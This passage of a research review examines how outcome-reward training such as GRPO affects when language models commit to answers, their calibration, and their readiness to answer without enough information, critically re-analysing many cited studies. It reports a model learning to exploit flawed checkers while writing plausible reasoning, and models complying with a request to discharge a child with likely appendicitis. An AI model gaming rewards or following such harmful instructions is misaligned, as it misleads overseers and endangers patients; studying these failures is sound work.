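Gai and colleagues interpret a score near zero on hard tasks as premature confidence. But a chain that is always wrong scores zero too, and plain GRPO left the model wrong on about four fifths of the hard puzzles. A rough correction is to assume that wrong chains score zero and divide the average score by the accuracy:

| Countdown version and training | Accuracy | Average score | Estimated score of correct chains |
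|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, plain GRPO | 79.2% | −0.276 | −0.35 |
| Easy, with shaping | 81.4% | −0.444 | −0.55 |
| Hard, plain GRPO | 19.1% | −0.018 | −0.09 |
| Hard, with shaping | 61.1% | −0.298 | −0.49 |

Even if correct chains on the hard version had scored −0.35, as they did on the easy version, the average on the hard version would have been only −0.07. Failure alone could therefore account for about four fifths of the difference between the two plain models.

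The rest of the difference suggests that the plain model did settle early on the hard puzzles it solved, though not necessarily prematurely. It solved those puzzles about 80% of the time, so they may have been the ones it could do with little or no working. The loss of accuracy came from the other puzzles, where the score doesn't show whether the model stuck to a wrong expression or searched to the end without success.

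Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* that tracking only the correct answer can be misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on math tasks with flawed setups. In one version, each question's number was secretly its answer. In another, the automatic checker also accepted any answer divisible by 5. The model learned to exploit both flaws while still writing plausible reasoning.

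Zhang and colleagues called a response a shortcut if its answer passed only because of the flaw. Repeated forced answers agreed with each other earlier in shortcut responses than in honest ones. How early they agreed separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.92 for the hidden answers and 0.94 for the faulty checker. Measuring confidence in the correct answer instead gave an AUC of 0.10 with the faulty checker, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, because the model had committed early to wrong answers.

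This is good evidence that an outcome reward can teach early commitment when a shortcut earns the reward. It is weaker evidence about training with sound questions and a sound checker. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model this way, but mainly to compare its rewards and accuracy with those of the models that had learned shortcuts.

### The same models before and after training

To show that training makes models commit earlier, a study has to take the same measurement on the same model before and after training. Gai and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Their Countdown case study compares trained checkpoints only with each other. For three Qwen3 models before training, they report the share of chemistry chains above various thresholds, but after training they report average scores on a broader set of science questions. On hard mathematics, the average scores after training were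 between −0.46 and −0.52. A steady rise in confidence from 0% to 100% would score −0.70, so those models' confidence still built fairly gradually.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, did make the comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 tasks, one at a time, and measured how much its answers depended on its reasoning before and after. To do this, they cut each chain after every token and compared the probability of the model's own final answer at that point with its probability after the full chain:

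CIR = average over all cuts of JS(probability at the cut, probability after the full chain)

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. A CIR near 0 means the answer was about as likely before the reasoning as after it. CIR is based on the model's own answer, so a wrong answer reached late does not count as early commitment.

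CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It rose on others, including Countdown, which Gai and colleagues rely on for much of their case. On the hardest MATH benchmark problems, it rose from 0.23 to 0.51 while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Yu and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of the model and different Countdown puzzles, so the two Countdown results can both be right. Together they show that outcome training doesn't always increase early commitment, even on Countdown.

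On many of the tasks with low CIR, written reasoning may have been unnecessary, and a model that learns to ignore reasoning it doesn't need is committing early but not prematurely. Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer directly. On tasks where the reasoning model ended with both low CIR and reasoning too vague for another model to reconstruct the answer, it was on average 5 points less accurate than the model that answered directly. On the remaining tasks, it was 18 points more accurate.

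Eight of the low-CIR tasks, including small sudoku puzzles and operations on grids of numbers, are more worrying. With outcome training alone, average CIR on these tasks fell from about 0.10 to 0.05, and accuracy levelled off at about 30%. Yu and colleagues also tried first fine-tuning the model on 64 or 512 worked solutions from o3-mini, with the final answers removed. CIR then reached about 0.4 during the same outcome training, and accuracy rose to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of solutions. Outcome training alone had therefore left the model with reasoning that it barely used, although useful reasoning was possible on these tasks.

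That fits the accessibility idea, and so does the finding that tasks with higher initial CIR tended to end with higher CIR (correlation 0.40). The worked solutions may have taught the model how to do the tasks as well as how to reason about them. But even two or eight solutions, which could hardly have taught it much about eight tasks, raised the final CIR to between 0.18 and 0.28.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two models that already wrote long chains of thought. Their main test inserts hints into questions and checks whether a second model can tell from the reasoning when a hint changed the answer. Outcome training often improved scores on this test, mostly in the first 300 steps. Xiong and colleagues attribute this mainly to narrower, more predictable responses and more attention to the question, rather than to the answers depending more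 on the reasoning. A chain can therefore become more informative to a supervisor without having more influence on the answer. Training on very hard problems brought almost no improvement compared with problems of medium difficulty, as we would expect if the model had few good attempts to learn from.

### Longer reasoning and more checking

The best-known evidence that outcome training encourages thorough reasoning comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, which had learned to predict text but had not been further trained to follow instructions or reason. The reward depended only on the response's correctness and format. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew steadily longer. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. It also suddenly began using the word "wait"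 more often, which the paper calls an "aha moment".

Later work suggests that the training amplified these habits more than it created them. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's base model already wrote "wait" and "aha" when solving mathematics problems. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without it. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), responses from most Qwen2.5 models became longer during training with no increase in self-reflection.

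*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning to a base model that hardly used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 the word remained almost absent. In OLMo-3, the word first became common when the developers added reasoning examples to the later stages of ordinary training, going from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per thousand tokens. Reinforcement learning then raised that rate to about 12.7.

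Some of the extra uses of "wait" and similar words were responses to actual errors. Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into partial solutions and checked whether the model soon wrote one of these words. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 became better at distinguishing solutions with errors from those without, but it also interrupted itself more readily in general. This is evidence against the idea that outcome training always makes models less willing to reconsider, although a model can notice an error without changing its answer.

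Training can also revive reasoning that a model has in another mode. Qwen3 models can either think at length or answer without a separate thinking stage. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained them with an outcome reward in the mode without thinking:

| Qwen3-8B on AIME problems | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words per response |
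|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking, before training | 17% | 2,700 | 1.3 |
| Without thinking, after training | 43% | 7,200 | 13.0 |
| With thinking, before training | 74% | 16,000–18,000 | 120–130 |

Training had moved the model part of the way towards its own thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues identified a small part of the trained model's activations that distinguishes the two modes. Replacing that part with the original model's values during generation removed 75% of the gain in accuracy. They also found that GRPO tended to favour the responses most like the thinking mode. Good reasoning was highly accessible here because the model already knew how to do it, and the outcome reward made it more frequent.

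None of these studies of length and reflection measured when the model settled on its answer. A model can write "wait" many times after its answer has stopped changing, and Kang and colleagues found that most reflection confirms an answer the model has already given. Longer responses therefore don't refute the claim that training encourages early commitment, but they do show that outcome training doesn't usually make reasoning disappear the way it did in Gai and colleagues' Countdown runs.

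### Do hard problems lead to earlier commitment?

Gai and colleagues' conclusion about difficulty seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues, who found that large reasoning models settle on an answer later when the question is harder. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the text of eight reasoning models. The first candidate answer appeared later in the chain of thought on AIME problems than on the easier MATH500 problems.

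The studies disagree partly because they measured commitment differently. The other two teams tracked the model's answers whether they were right or wrong. Gai and colleagues' training score tracks only the correct answer, so their results on hard puzzles don't separate early commitment from failure to solve the puzzle.

The models also differed in ability before they were measured. The large reasoning models had already learned to work through hard problems, where their early guesses were usually poor, so their answers had to come later. Qwen2.5-3B was still learning to solve Countdown, and after plain GRPO on the hard version, it still couldn't solve most of the puzzles even with 128 attempts. A hard problem may therefore delay commitment in a model that can work through it and encourage guessing in one that can't. Researchers could test this by training one model on puzzles of several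 difficulties, tracking its own final answer from before the first training step, and reporting correct and wrong answers separately.

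## Do models reason themselves into confidence, and does training make it worse?

On factual questions, reasoning usually makes a model's stated confidence more accurate, often by lowering it. Outcome training can make a model's output more concentrated, but in the studies that measured stated confidence before and after training, overconfidence fell overall because accuracy rose faster than confidence.

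Studies on this question can seem to disagree because some measure the confidence a model states, others the probability of its tokens, and others the agreement between separate attempts at a question. A model might state 80% confidence, reach the same answer in all ten attempts, and still give each response a tiny probability because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

### Confidence over the course of reasoning

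*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. Each model answered questions from six question sets and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical to the third decimal place on all six question sets, so one model's figures were probably copied by mistake. Without those figures, the count is 27 out of 30.

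A reasoning model can be better calibrated without being more accurate. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but its calibration error was lower (0.209 compared with 0.246).

Yoon and colleagues also cut chains of thought at eleven points and asked for an answer and a confidence level at each. They used factual questions, for which reasoning changes accuracy little. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the chain went on, while the ordinary models' calibration did not consistently improve. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every cut. Its stated confidence rose when the model recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. So even when reasoning doesn't change a model's answer, it can improve the model's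 estimate of how likely that answer is to be right.

To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, the researchers removed one part at a time from this model's chains and asked again:

| What the model had before stating its confidence | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| The full chain of thought | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| No passage assessing its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
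| No hedging phrases such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| No chain of thought | 0.150 | 0.359 |

A chain that contained only support for the final answer left the model about as badly calibrated as no chain. Such one-sided reasoning resembles that of the doctors who played down evidence for a competing diagnosis. However, the model may have been responding partly to the tone of the text, because removing the hedging phrases, which contain no facts about the question, made it more overconfident.

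These figures also suggest that reasoning lowered the model's confidence. Average confidence cannot exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error. On NonambigQA, the model was right 49% of the time after full reasoning, so its average confidence was at most 69%. Without reasoning, it was right 46% of the time, and if it was overconfident at every confidence level it used, its average confidence was about 82%.

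Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the opposite conclusion by varying how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for thinking. They gave the model statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports and asked it to guess whether scientists had marked their confidence in each one as low, medium, high or very high. On a numerical version of this scale, its guesses were 6% too high on average without thinking and 21.3% too high with a limit of 384 tokens. On a similar task about whether substances cause cancer, the overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

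This task tests a model's judgement of other people's confidence. A model that guesses "high" for a statement the scientists marked "medium" counts as overconfident, even if it would have given that guess only a 30% chance of being right. The increases Lacombe and colleagues quote also come from the first few hundred tokens of a range that extended to 24,576, so they don't show that confidence keeps growing with longer reasoning.

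Accuracy on the climate statements did not change steadily either. It was 41.7% without thinking, 45.0% at the best small budget, 35.7% at 768 tokens and 41.7% at the maximum. With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so the early gain may be due to chance. The larger drop to 35.7% is harder to attribute to chance, although 768 tokens was the worst of many budgets tested.

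Letting the model search the web raised its accuracy to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models lack evidence more than reasoning. But the IPCC's reports are online and print the label directly after each statement, so the model may have looked up the answer.

The findings of Yoon and colleagues may not extend to questions that a model mostly gets wrong. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested one of the same pairs of models on harder factual questions, counting only those that both models attempted. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B each got about 17% right, but the reasoning model, R1-Distill, had a higher calibration error (0.640 compared with 0.591). Yoon and colleagues had noticed that R1-Distill rarely states a confidence below 55%, and even 55% would be far too high for questions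 it gets right about 17% of the time.

### The same model before and after outcome training

None of these comparisons isolates reinforcement learning. R1-Distill, for instance, learned to reason by imitating another model. Two studies test the effect of reinforcement learning more directly, one by Ma and colleagues and the other, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, by Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026). Both teams trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. The AUC in the table measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

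| Measurement | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, mathematics, token probability | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Ma, mathematics, stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Fan, mathematics, stated confidence | 43.9% → 70.6% | 0.472 → 0.199 | 0.644 → 0.775 |
| Fan, programming, stated confidence | 45.5% → 58.1% | 0.418 → 0.182 | 0.690 → 0.753 |

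Calibration error fell in every row, but it can fall without a model becoming more cautious. If Fan and colleagues' model was overconfident at every confidence level it used, its average stated confidence in mathematics was about 91% before training and 90% after. Under the same assumption, average stated confidence in Ma and colleagues' model rose from about 90% to 95%, while accuracy rose by 11 points.

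Ma and colleagues conclude that outcome training makes overconfidence worse. They report that average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, and that positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This measure groups answers by confidence and counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. They say both results are from the 2024 AIME, but the calibration errors match their average over five sets of mathematics problems. On the AIME alone, the error rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

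The rise in positive calibration error is hard to interpret. Under the paper's formula, this error cannot exceed the ordinary calibration error, because it adds up only some of the same gaps. Yet the paper reports a positive calibration error of 0.362 after training and an ordinary calibration error of 0.248. Ma and colleagues may have averaged over only the answers in the overconfident bins. If so, the average gap in those bins widened, but fewer answers may have fallen into them.

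The rise in average confidence has a similar problem. If confidence on the AIME averaged 0.98 when accuracy was 42.5%, the calibration error would be at least 0.555, but the paper reports 0.370. The two results probably use different measures of confidence. Ma and colleagues define token-based confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response. For a response of 1,000 tokens, that product could reach 0.98 only if the typical token had a probability of about 0.99998. An average of 0.98 per token would fit the reported rise better, but it would measure how predictable the wording had become, not how likely the answer was to be right.

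In the same paper, the positive calibration error of stated confidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363. More worryingly, the model's stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones after training (AUC 0.532). Fan and colleagues found the opposite, although their result varied considerably between training runs. The effect of outcome training on this ability is therefore still unclear.

Part of the difficulty is that models state very few different numbers. Fan and colleagues measure this with an effective number of levels:

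effective levels = 1 / Σ (share of answers given each value)²

If a model assigns 95% confidence to 60% of its answers, 100% to 30% and 90% to 10%, it has 1 / (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 2.2 effective confidence levels. The tested model's confidence scores were already bunched before training, and it still had fewer than ten effective levels after GRPO.

The trained model's token probabilities contained more information about whether its answers were right than the confidence number it wrote. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of writing 0.9 and a 40% chance of writing 0.6. It might write 0.9, but the average weighted by those chances is 0.78. When Fan and colleagues used this kind of average in place of the written number, the trained model's AUC in mathematics, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.775 to 0.864.

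Tu and colleagues compared finished models, so their evidence on training is less direct. Their reinforcement-learning models had slightly lower calibration errors than the distilled models of the same size, 0.684 against 0.692 at 14 billion parameters and 0.600 against 0.640 at 32 billion. The difference was larger between DeepSeek-V3 (0.496) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.317). R1 was 7 points more accurate, which explains less than half of that difference. If both models were overconfident throughout, R1's average stated confidence was about 11 points lower. R1's training involved more than an outcome reward, so the reward alone may not explain the lower error.

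### Does an outcome reward require certainty?

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence is built into outcome training. In their first proof, they conclude that, without a term that encourages variety, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. But a policy that divides its probability among correct responses earns the same reward. If a model has two correct responses to the 41 puzzle, which reach 7×5+10−4 by different routes, its average reward is 1 whether it always writes the first, always writes the second, or chooses between them at random.

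Ma and colleagues concede this point in their appendix. They show that any mixture of correct responses achieves the maximum reward, then restrict their conclusion to "extreme points", which are by definition the policies that put all their probability on one response. The reward therefore allows this kind of collapse but doesn't require it. A model that collapsed onto a correct response also wouldn't be overconfident, because its answer would be right. Ma and colleagues add that the certainty could carry over to similar questions where the same response is wrong. That is plausible, but their proof doesn't show how often it would happen.

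When the model can't tell which answer is right, maximizing the reward does require certainty in one sense, because the model must always give the most likely answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, give the example of a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. If appendicitis is correct in 70% of such cases and a kidney stone in the other 30%, a model that always answers "appendicitis" earns an average reward of 0.70. One that gives each diagnosis as often as it is correct earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

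Outcome training therefore favours a model whose attempts all give the same answer. Anyone who treated that agreement as a measure of confidence would infer 100% when the correct figure was 70%. The model could still state 70% without losing any reward, because the reward doesn't depend on its stated confidence.

A second proof by Ma and colleagues concerns the direction of each training update. If a model's correct responses tend to have higher confidence, making them more likely also raises its average confidence. Ma and colleagues conclude that training for accuracy conflicts with calibration when a model is already overconfident. However, their calculation of the effect on calibration holds accuracy fixed, even though the update improves accuracy.

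A model might be right 60% of the time, with 90% confidence in its right answers and 70% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence would be 82%, which is 22 points too high. If training raised its accuracy to 80% without changing those two confidence levels, its average confidence would rise, as the proof predicts, but only to 86%, so its overconfidence would fall to 6 points.

### Why the alternatives tend to disappear

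Researchers measure how widely a model spreads its probability with entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy falls to 0.47 bits if one answer has a probability of 90%, and to 0 if it has a probability of 100%. Puri and colleagues cite several papers reporting that entropy collapses during training with right-or-wrong rewards. Tu and colleagues describe related work in which outputs converged on a pattern that was already dominant before training.

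A simplified example shows why this could happen even when the reward doesn't require it. Suppose a model writes correct response X with probability 0.5, correct response Y with probability 0.1, and a wrong response with probability 0.4. The average reward is 0.6. In a basic form of policy-gradient training, each response's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) changes in proportion to

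probability × (reward − average reward)

This gives 0.20 for X, 0.04 for Y and −0.24 for the wrong response. X and Y are equally good, but X gets five times the push because the model writes it five times as often. With a step size of 1, X goes from 5 to 5.9 times as likely as Y. The pushes fade as the wrong response disappears, so on average this process stops short of complete collapse. Chance can cause further collapse, because a group of rollouts that happens to include X but not Y reinforces only X.

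Puri and colleagues' experiment on medical diagnosis suggests that a model can keep alternatives it rarely samples. They trained Qwen3-8B to give one diagnosis per case, in cases where several were acceptable. When they sampled it three times, it gave fewer than two distinct diagnoses on average. When they asked the same model to list three diagnoses in one response, 99% were distinct, and a slightly larger share were acceptable (67% compared with 62%).

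The main results don't include the original model sampled three times in the same way, so they don't show how much variety training removed. Committing to one diagnosis also had a benefit, as the model's single answer was right 50% of the time, compared with 42% for the first diagnosis on its list.

### Overconfidence about chance events

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found a case where training clearly produced overconfidence and traced it to a step in GRPO. They trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no events that depend partly on chance. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Unlike a right-or-wrong reward, this reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability.

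In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, a minimal model trained with GRPO learned to predict 99% for every kind that happened more than half the time and 1% for every other kind. The researchers then used data from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a given gene would strongly affect a cell.

| Training algorithm | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
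|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. Neither RLOO nor PPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls. It was almost the same for all four algorithms, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

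Two rollouts can illustrate the cause. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the first rollout predicts 70% while the second predicts 90%. If the event happens, the first gets a reward of −0.36 and the second gets −0.11. If it doesn't, they get −1.20 and −2.30.

| Advantage of the 90% prediction | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without division | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
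| With division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without division by the standard deviation, the 90% prediction gains a little when the event happens and loses much more when it doesn't, so on average training favours the correct 70%. Division makes the gain and the loss the same size, so training favours the 90% prediction because the event usually happens. For the same reason, training would favour a 99% prediction over a 90% one, which fits the extreme predictions in the simulation. The distortion is weaker in larger groups, but it grows as the model's predictions become more extreme.

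The same reward produced good calibration with the other algorithms, so the fault lies in GRPO's estimate of the advantage. The result also doesn't carry over directly to mathematics. With a right-or-wrong reward and a yes-or-no question, if three rollouts answer "yes" and one answers "no", their rewards have the same standard deviation whichever answer is correct. Dividing by it therefore doesn't shrink the penalty for being wrong relative to the reward for being right.

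Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to events with more than two outcomes. They show that, in large groups, GRPO trains the model towards a distorted set of probabilities:

distorted probability of an outcome ∝ true probability / standard deviation of the rewards if that outcome happens

The distortion can also make a model underconfident. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the standard deviations are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The model is then trained towards 33%, 40% and 27%, which is less certain than the true distribution and makes the wrong outcome the most likely. In Ye and colleagues' experiments on forecasting world events, however, the distortion made predictions too extreme. Dividing by the standard deviation worsened the probabilities as training went on but left accuracy largely unchanged.

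### Rewarding agreement or certainty

GRPO can also remove variety even when the reward is meant to preserve it. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) study rewards that depend on the other responses in the group. Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" to a survey question, and a developer wants a model to answer "yes" 60% of the time. One suitable reward compares responses in pairs. Each response earns twice the share of people who gave the same answer, minus 1 if the other response in the pair also gave that answer.

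If both rollouts say "yes", each earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and neither has an advantage. If they differ, "yes" earns 1.2 and "no" earns 0.8, so "yes" is reinforced. The deduction applies to both rollouts or to neither, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. As a result, the model learns to say "yes" every time. By Gao and colleagues' formula, training would settle at 80% "yes" with four rollouts and 73% with eight. On real survey questions with two rollouts, GRPO raised the model's squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while a corrected version lowered it to 0.08. These runs already left out division by the standard deviation, so removing that step doesn't solve this problem.

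A developer without an answer key might deliberately reward agreement by treating the most common answer in a group of the model's attempts as correct. This can raise accuracy at first. Suppose the model's most common answer is right on 70% of questions, and on those questions it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 30%, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one only 20% of the time. Accuracy starts at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48%. If the model learns to always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%.

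The gain comes entirely from questions the model already answered correctly more than half the time. On the others, accuracy falls from 20% to zero. Agreement reaches 100% on both kinds, so it no longer helps detect errors.

Accuracy could then collapse if training continued on new questions. A model that answered 0 to everything would always agree with itself and earn the full reward. On hard questions, where real attempts produce many different answers, always answering 0 would earn more than trying to solve the problem. A majority vote measures only agreement, so it cannot penalise this strategy as an answer key would.

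Rewarding token probability instead of agreement gives a model a more direct incentive to stop early. If the reward is the probability of the whole response, a 20-token answer with a probability of 0.95 per token gets a reward of 0.36. A 1,000-token solution with 0.99 per token gets about 0.00004, even though each token is more probable. Averaging over the tokens removes the advantage of short responses, but a model can then increase its reward by repeating itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

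## Do models answer when they lack the information to do so?

Models often answer questions without the information they need, particularly when nothing in the question looks urgent or when the format seems to require an answer. Outcome training can make this worse. But some of the best-known evidence comes from models that learned to reason by imitation, so it can't show the effect of reward.

### Medical questions with no correct option

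Handler and colleagues tested five models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7) between November 2025 and April 2026, so their results may not hold for models released since. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on American medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on more than 60 African medical schools. They removed the correct option from half the questions in each set and mixed the altered questions with the intact ones. The models had to choose the best answer, or abstain if no option was appropriate.

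When the correct option was missing, the models still chose one of the others on 55% to 81% of the MedQA questions and 53% to 82% of the AfriMed-QA questions. Handler and colleagues then tried a safety prompt that told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The average rate of false answers fell from about 70% to 48% on both sets. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on MedQA, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right. The other four models' accuracy on those questions fell by an average of only one percentage point.

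These false answers may not be premature closure, because removing an option takes nothing out of the case description. A doctor could still work out the diagnosis without asking the patient anything else. The test measures whether a model will reject every option listed. Exam candidates who can't find the right answer usually pick the closest one, and a model may do the same because the format requires a letter. Some questions also ask how to manage the patient, and the second-best treatment may be defensible once the best one is removed.

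The effect of the safety prompt suggests that the models answered partly because the format called for an answer. With that prompt, the four models other than Grok 3 abstained about 18 points more often when no option was correct, and lost almost no accuracy when one was. If they could not detect that the correct option was missing, the stricter instruction should have increased abstention about equally on both kinds of question. On the additional questions where they abstained, they seem to have had some indication that no option fit, but they chose one anyway under the ordinary prompt. The false answers that remained could reflect a stronger tendency to follow the format or a failure to detect that the correct option was missing.

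Researchers could separate these explanations by asking for a diagnosis before showing the options. A model that names the removed answer and then picks a wrong letter is following the format, while one that starts with a wrong diagnosis has made a medical mistake. Comparing the models' confidence on intact and altered questions would also help. Handler and colleagues asked for a confidence score with every choice but don't report that comparison.

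The answer format also matters outside medicine. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model, OSS-120B, on questions about people's rankings of items. Some of the questions had no answer that followed from the rankings. When the models could reply freely, they did much worse on these questions than on matched questions with an answer, and in several settings they almost never recognised that an answer didn't follow. Offering the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks, but on one task it also led Claude to choose that option when the rankings did settle the question.

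### Patients who leave out details

People who describe their symptoms to a chatbot don't supply a list of options, so Handler and colleagues also used 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Physicians had labelled 181 of these as low-risk but lacking context, and 180 as potentially urgent and lacking context. Another 250 contained enough context to answer, and the last 250 called for hedging or clarification.

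The models closed prematurely on 73% to 96% of the low-risk questions that lacked context, but only 5% to 36% of the urgent ones. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but overlook missing context when a case seems harmless. In one low-risk case, a patient described recurring hand tremors without a clear cause. Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible diagnoses and interim advice before recommending follow-up. With a safety prompt, it mentioned possible causes briefly and focused on advising the patient to see a healthcare provider and explaining when to seek emergency care. Its score on the physicians' criteria rose from 0.08 to 0.75.

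The rates of premature closure on low-risk and urgent questions are hard to compare because they measure different omissions. A response to a low-risk question counted as premature closure if it answered without asking for clarification, while a response to an urgent question counted if it gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care. A model that never asks a question but sends everyone with chest pain to hospital would fail the first test and pass the second. The low rate on urgent questions therefore shows that models recognise many emergencies, but it doesn't show that they notice when information is missing in urgent cases.

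The prompts may also have discouraged questions. The ordinary prompt asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response". The safety prompt told the model to recommend immediate care in an emergency and to express uncertainty when it lacked information, but did not tell it to ask for more. Over all 861 questions, the safety prompt lowered the rate of premature closure by only 4 to 8 percentage points, from an average of 30% to 23%. A prompt that invited questions might have lowered it further.

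The 30% average understates how often the models answered prematurely when they lacked enough context, because it includes the 250 questions with enough context, where a direct answer could not count as premature closure. Without those questions, the average is about 42%.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 also served as judges, and the main results rely on GPT-5.4's judgements. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate on HealthBench, at 21%, compared with 24% for Grok 3 and 45% for DeepSeek R1. The two judges agreed fairly well, so any bias by GPT-5.4 towards its own answers is unlikely to explain its gap with DeepSeek R1, but it could affect the smaller gap with Grok 3.

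### Is readiness to answer a single trait?

The last test in the study used 191 requests that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. One described a five-year-old with fever, nausea, three days of sharp pain in the lower right abdomen, and other signs that strongly suggested appendicitis. The model was told to write notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics and a follow-up the next morning. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 pointed out the risk but still committed to the plan, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

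The table shows the share of responses in each test that Handler and colleagues counted as premature closure, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the safety prompt.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, no correct option | 81% → 65% | 78% → 53% | 75% → 29% | 64% → 42% | 55% → 48% |
| AfriMed-QA, no correct option | 82% → 66% | 74% → 48% | 73% → 34% | 68% → 47% | 53% → 45% |
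| HealthBench | 25% → 19% | 45% → 38% | 24% → 16% | 21% → 16% | 34% → 28% |
| Adversarial requests | 59% → 51% | 91% → 82% | 90% → 76% | 74% → 54% | 77% → 62% |

With the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on both multiple-choice sets and best on the adversarial requests. The five models rank in the same order on MedQA and AfriMed-QA, so the differences between them on multiple-choice questions seem to be real. But their ranking on MedQA is almost unrelated to their ranking on the adversarial requests (rank correlation −0.1). If a general readiness to answer caused all these failures, we would expect the rankings to be more alike, though five models are too few to establish much.

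The appendicitis case suggests why they differ. The models had enough information, since the symptoms pointed clearly to an emergency. In some responses, they correctly named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis but still documented the discharge, following an instruction that contradicted their own conclusion. That is dangerous, but it is closer to excessive obedience than to the error of the doctors who stopped looking for a second diagnosis.

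### When the evidence arrives in stages

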